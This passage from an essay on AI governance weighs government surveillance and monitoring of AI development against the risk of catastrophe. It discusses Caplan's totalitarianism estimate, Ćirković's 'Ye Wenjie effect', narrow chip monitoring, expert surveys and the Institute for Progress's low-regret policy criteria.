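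Their network would need to take immediate physical action against any part that stopped following the rules, not just raise an alarm, and it would hold what they call an effective monopoly of force. Such a system could be dangerous even if nobody controlled it centrally. It would also have to run on very secure computers. They say most of the necessary techniques have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, but the world has built trillions of dollars' worth of software on insecure foundations. Nobody has built the network yet, so a government can't currently choose it over an ordinary inspectorate.

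### Oppression that lasts

The inequality refers to lasting oppression because people can recover from a tyranny that ends. In an Econlib summary (2005) of his chapter *The totalitarian threat* (Caplan, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan says the best thing about totalitarian regimes is that the main ones didn't last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives.

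A totalitarian world government would leave its subjects no freer country to envy or flee to. In a passage he quotes on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that such a government will emerge within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He worries that exaggerated fears of doomsday will become the excuse for it, and that uniting the world against a threat could be worse than the threat itself.

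Caplan calls the figure a guess. Spread evenly over the thousand years, it comes to about 0.5 per cent a century. If monitoring doubled that, Δq would be about half a percentage point over a century, as in Example A, where monitoring passed the test. So his figure doesn't show that monitoring is worse than the danger. He reached a similar conclusion because he thought the dangers were tiny. In 2008 he doubted that AI was a greater threat to anyone's life than flying, and wrote that only nuclear war gave him pause. He also said he had never lost a night's sleep over totalitarianism.

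Monitoring by one country is far from world government, but it could help a national regime survive the death of a dictator if the successor inherited a working surveillance system and had no reason to loosen control. An international body that counts chips is a smaller step towards Caplan's scenario than a global system that watches people, because counting chips could do much less to suppress a rebellion.

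Caplan also claims, according to a review of the book *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better at dealing with those they take seriously. If he is right, a surveillance state would deal best with dangers it already recognised, whereas universal monitoring of software is supposed to catch dangers nobody has seen before.

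### Would surveillance create enemies?

Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who edited that book with Bostrom, thinks the panopticon could increase the danger it is meant to prevent. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, he argues that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation if they could. He names the effect after an astrophysicist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites aliens to invade the Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. More surveillance would create more such people, and their existence would justify still more surveillance.

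A novel isn't evidence, and Ćirković gives no figures for how many people repression turns into would-be mass murderers. The effect might also be small. Bostrom estimated that halving the number of such people would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. By the same reasoning, doubling the number would raise the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, and even moderately effective surveillance would more than offset that. This also weakens the case for Ćirković's remedy, which is to persuade such people to change their minds. The effect would be more serious if surveillance radicalised people with unusual skills, as in the novel, or people who worked for the surveillance system.

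A surveillance state is also not obviously necessary. Cheap vaccines and good masks might stop an engineered pandemic even if nobody caught the person who started it. Bostrom can fairly answer that he was describing a technology so destructive that such defences fail, but then his argument applies only if someone develops such a technology.

Surveillance wouldn't be sufficient either, because the state has to want to prevent the disaster. Governments spend large sums subsidizing fossil fuels and wasteful farming, and they could simply stop. A state that watched everyone would also have reason to develop dangerous weapons itself to stay in power, and would have little to fear from inspectors. Those weapons could raise the risk of disaster overall, making Δp negative.

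Ćirković concedes in a footnote that something like the panopticon might be necessary in an unlucky world, but he objects that governments could do a good deal before resorting to it.

### The case for accepting heavy controls

Some people think AI is so likely to kill everyone that almost any effective control would be justified. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has called for airstrikes on unauthorised data centres, even at the risk of war, because he thinks a war that people survive is better than extinction. Howard cites this proposal as proof of where enforcement leads.

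The inequality shows why such people and their critics so rarely persuade each other. If the chance of catastrophe were 50 per cent and the other losses and risks were those in Example B, universal monitoring would pass the test even if it removed only 2 per cent of the danger. That reverses the verdict, but it also means that a scheme could oppress a great many people, leave almost all of the danger in place, and still count as worthwhile.

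A high estimate of the risk is therefore a reason to look for the most effective control, which is unlikely to be monitoring programmers. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who are about as worried as anyone, mostly propose controlling chips and restricting research. An agency that assigned its best staff to review 50,000 innocent developers would have fewer people to inspect data centres.

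Others, including Barnett in *The Closing Window*, defend narrow monitoring as a way to avoid wider monitoring. The numbers in Example B help to test this argument. Suppose a scheme confined to frontier developers removed the same 0.1 percentage points of risk, cost almost nothing and did not itself endanger anyone's freedom, but might grow into universal monitoring. Its benefit is 1 and the cost of the universal scheme is 5.3, so the narrow scheme is worth having unless the chance of it becoming universal is more than about 19 per cent.

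Even that is a little unfair to Barnett, who expects delay to lead to wider monitoring. The relevant figure is how much a narrow scheme changes the chance of a wide one, and a narrow scheme might reduce that chance. Resident inspectors have worked in American nuclear plants since the 1970s and haven't spread to the rest of industry, but the FBI searched a foreign intelligence database for information on protesters and political donors. The difference may be that an inspector at a plant collects little information about anyone outside it. If so, how easily a scheme widens depends more on what information it stores than on how many companies it covers.

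### What do governance researchers think?

AI governance researchers' views on continuous monitoring depend on the kind. Few writers openly want the government to watch every programmer, and even Bostrom stops short of recommending it. Opinions about the narrower schemes are much more favourable.

| | Watching all programmers or computers | Watching chips and data centres | Reporting by, or inspection of, AI companies |
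|---|---|---|---|
| Howard | Rejects it | Thinks limits on computation are unenforceable | Wants disclosure when AI is connected to sensitive infrastructure |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Warn against increasingly harsh controls | Expect it to become impractical | Support transparency and incident reporting |
| Koonin | Does not discuss it | Doubts that it can control development | Supports continuous engagement with examiners |
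| Shavit | Rejects policing personal computers | Has studied how to do it | Not the subject of the work Howard cites |
| Barnett, Scher and colleagues | Hope to avoid it | Support it | Support it |

Several of the best-known critics aren't governance researchers. Koonin is a physicist, Caplan an economist, Ćirković an astronomer and Howard a programmer. They may still be right, but their views are little evidence of what governance researchers think.

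There is plenty of evidence that governance researchers take narrow monitoring seriously. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) classifies the policies in eight proposed international AI agreements, one of which lists about a hundred measures. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers ways to check limits on the research itself. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations' telecommunications agency (ITU), describes control of computing power as a key lever for governing AI. But people who write detailed proposals for monitoring are more likely than their colleagues to favour it, so these publications don't show what most governance researchers believe.

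No published survey seems to have asked experts whether governments should continuously monitor software or AI development. The closest is the survey in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), which was sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, of whom 51 replied. They rated 50 statements about what AI companies should do, and Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey*, report overwhelming support for testing models for dangerous abilities and for outside audits. An expert could agree with all of that and still not want the government to monitor development continuously. The sample is also small, and people who dislike the idea of AGI safety may have been less likely to answer.

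*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked about the thresholds above which a system should need further risk assessment or safeguards, not about continuous monitoring. Someone who wants a threshold may want developers of systems above it only to file a form.

Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 American adults for the research organisation RAND and found that they very strongly favoured monitoring and oversight of the most powerful AI systems. But "monitoring" could mean anything from an annual report to an official with access to a developer's systems, and people who want the government to monitor OpenAI may feel quite differently about it monitoring their own laptops.

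### What would critics do instead?

Howard would hold people responsible for harm they cause with AI, and would protect the things an attacker needs, such as chemical laboratories and machines that print DNA. Securing every such machine would be a big job, but he thinks a much smaller and less invasive one than restricting all the world's computers. Koonin also wants to harden power grids and other infrastructure. He would pursue international agreements only on narrow subjects where most countries have something to gain, such as AI that designs biological weapons or attacks the systems that control nuclear weapons.

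Narayanan and Kapoor's longer list includes early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for software developers who use AI to find flaws in their own programs. They would also protect the free press, since a healthy society copes better with shocks of any kind. Ćirković would start by mapping which technologies lead to which others, so that researchers could avoid the dangerous ones. Such a map would be very useful but hard to draw, since even the people who invented the transformer didn't know what it would lead to.

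Most of these measures would help even if AI turned out to be fairly harmless. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, has turned that idea into a test. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, published in August 2026, were responding to the AI company employees who had called for tools to slow AI development. They weren't sure that the benefits of slowing it would outweigh the harm, so they looked for preparations that a government would be unlikely to regret. They say a policy should:

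- target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated AI research and its dangers prove unlikely;
- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
- avoid creating a new regulatory body that somebody is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

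These criteria partly avoid the problem of estimating the chance of catastrophe. If a policy does almost no harm, the right side of the inequality is close to zero, so even a small benefit justifies it.

Universal monitoring clearly fails these criteria. It would cover millions of people whose work could never cause irreversible harm, slow them down, cost a lot even if the danger proved imaginary, and create a body that could obviously be misused. Chip registers do much better, because they target large clusters and cost little. Resident inspectors are harder to judge. They would meet the first three criteria if they stayed out of ordinary products, but if only one country had them, its companies might fall behind. Whether they met the last criterion, on misuse, would depend on who appointed them and what they could demand.

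Fist and colleagues also want developers to publish more about how far they have automated their own research, but would leave that voluntary. They want Congress to require developers to disclose information about risk management and incidents, and to protect whistleblowers. One bill they discuss, the FRONTIER Act of July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department periodic confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If its definition of an incident were broad enough, the Act might have shortened the month OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but not the time OpenAI took to notice it.

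They also recommend developing verification technology faster, so that governments that distrust each other could reach an agreement later. A government would be unlikely to regret funding that research. But if catastrophe is likely and close, low-regret measures may be too weak, and Fist and colleagues present theirs as preparation for stronger ones.
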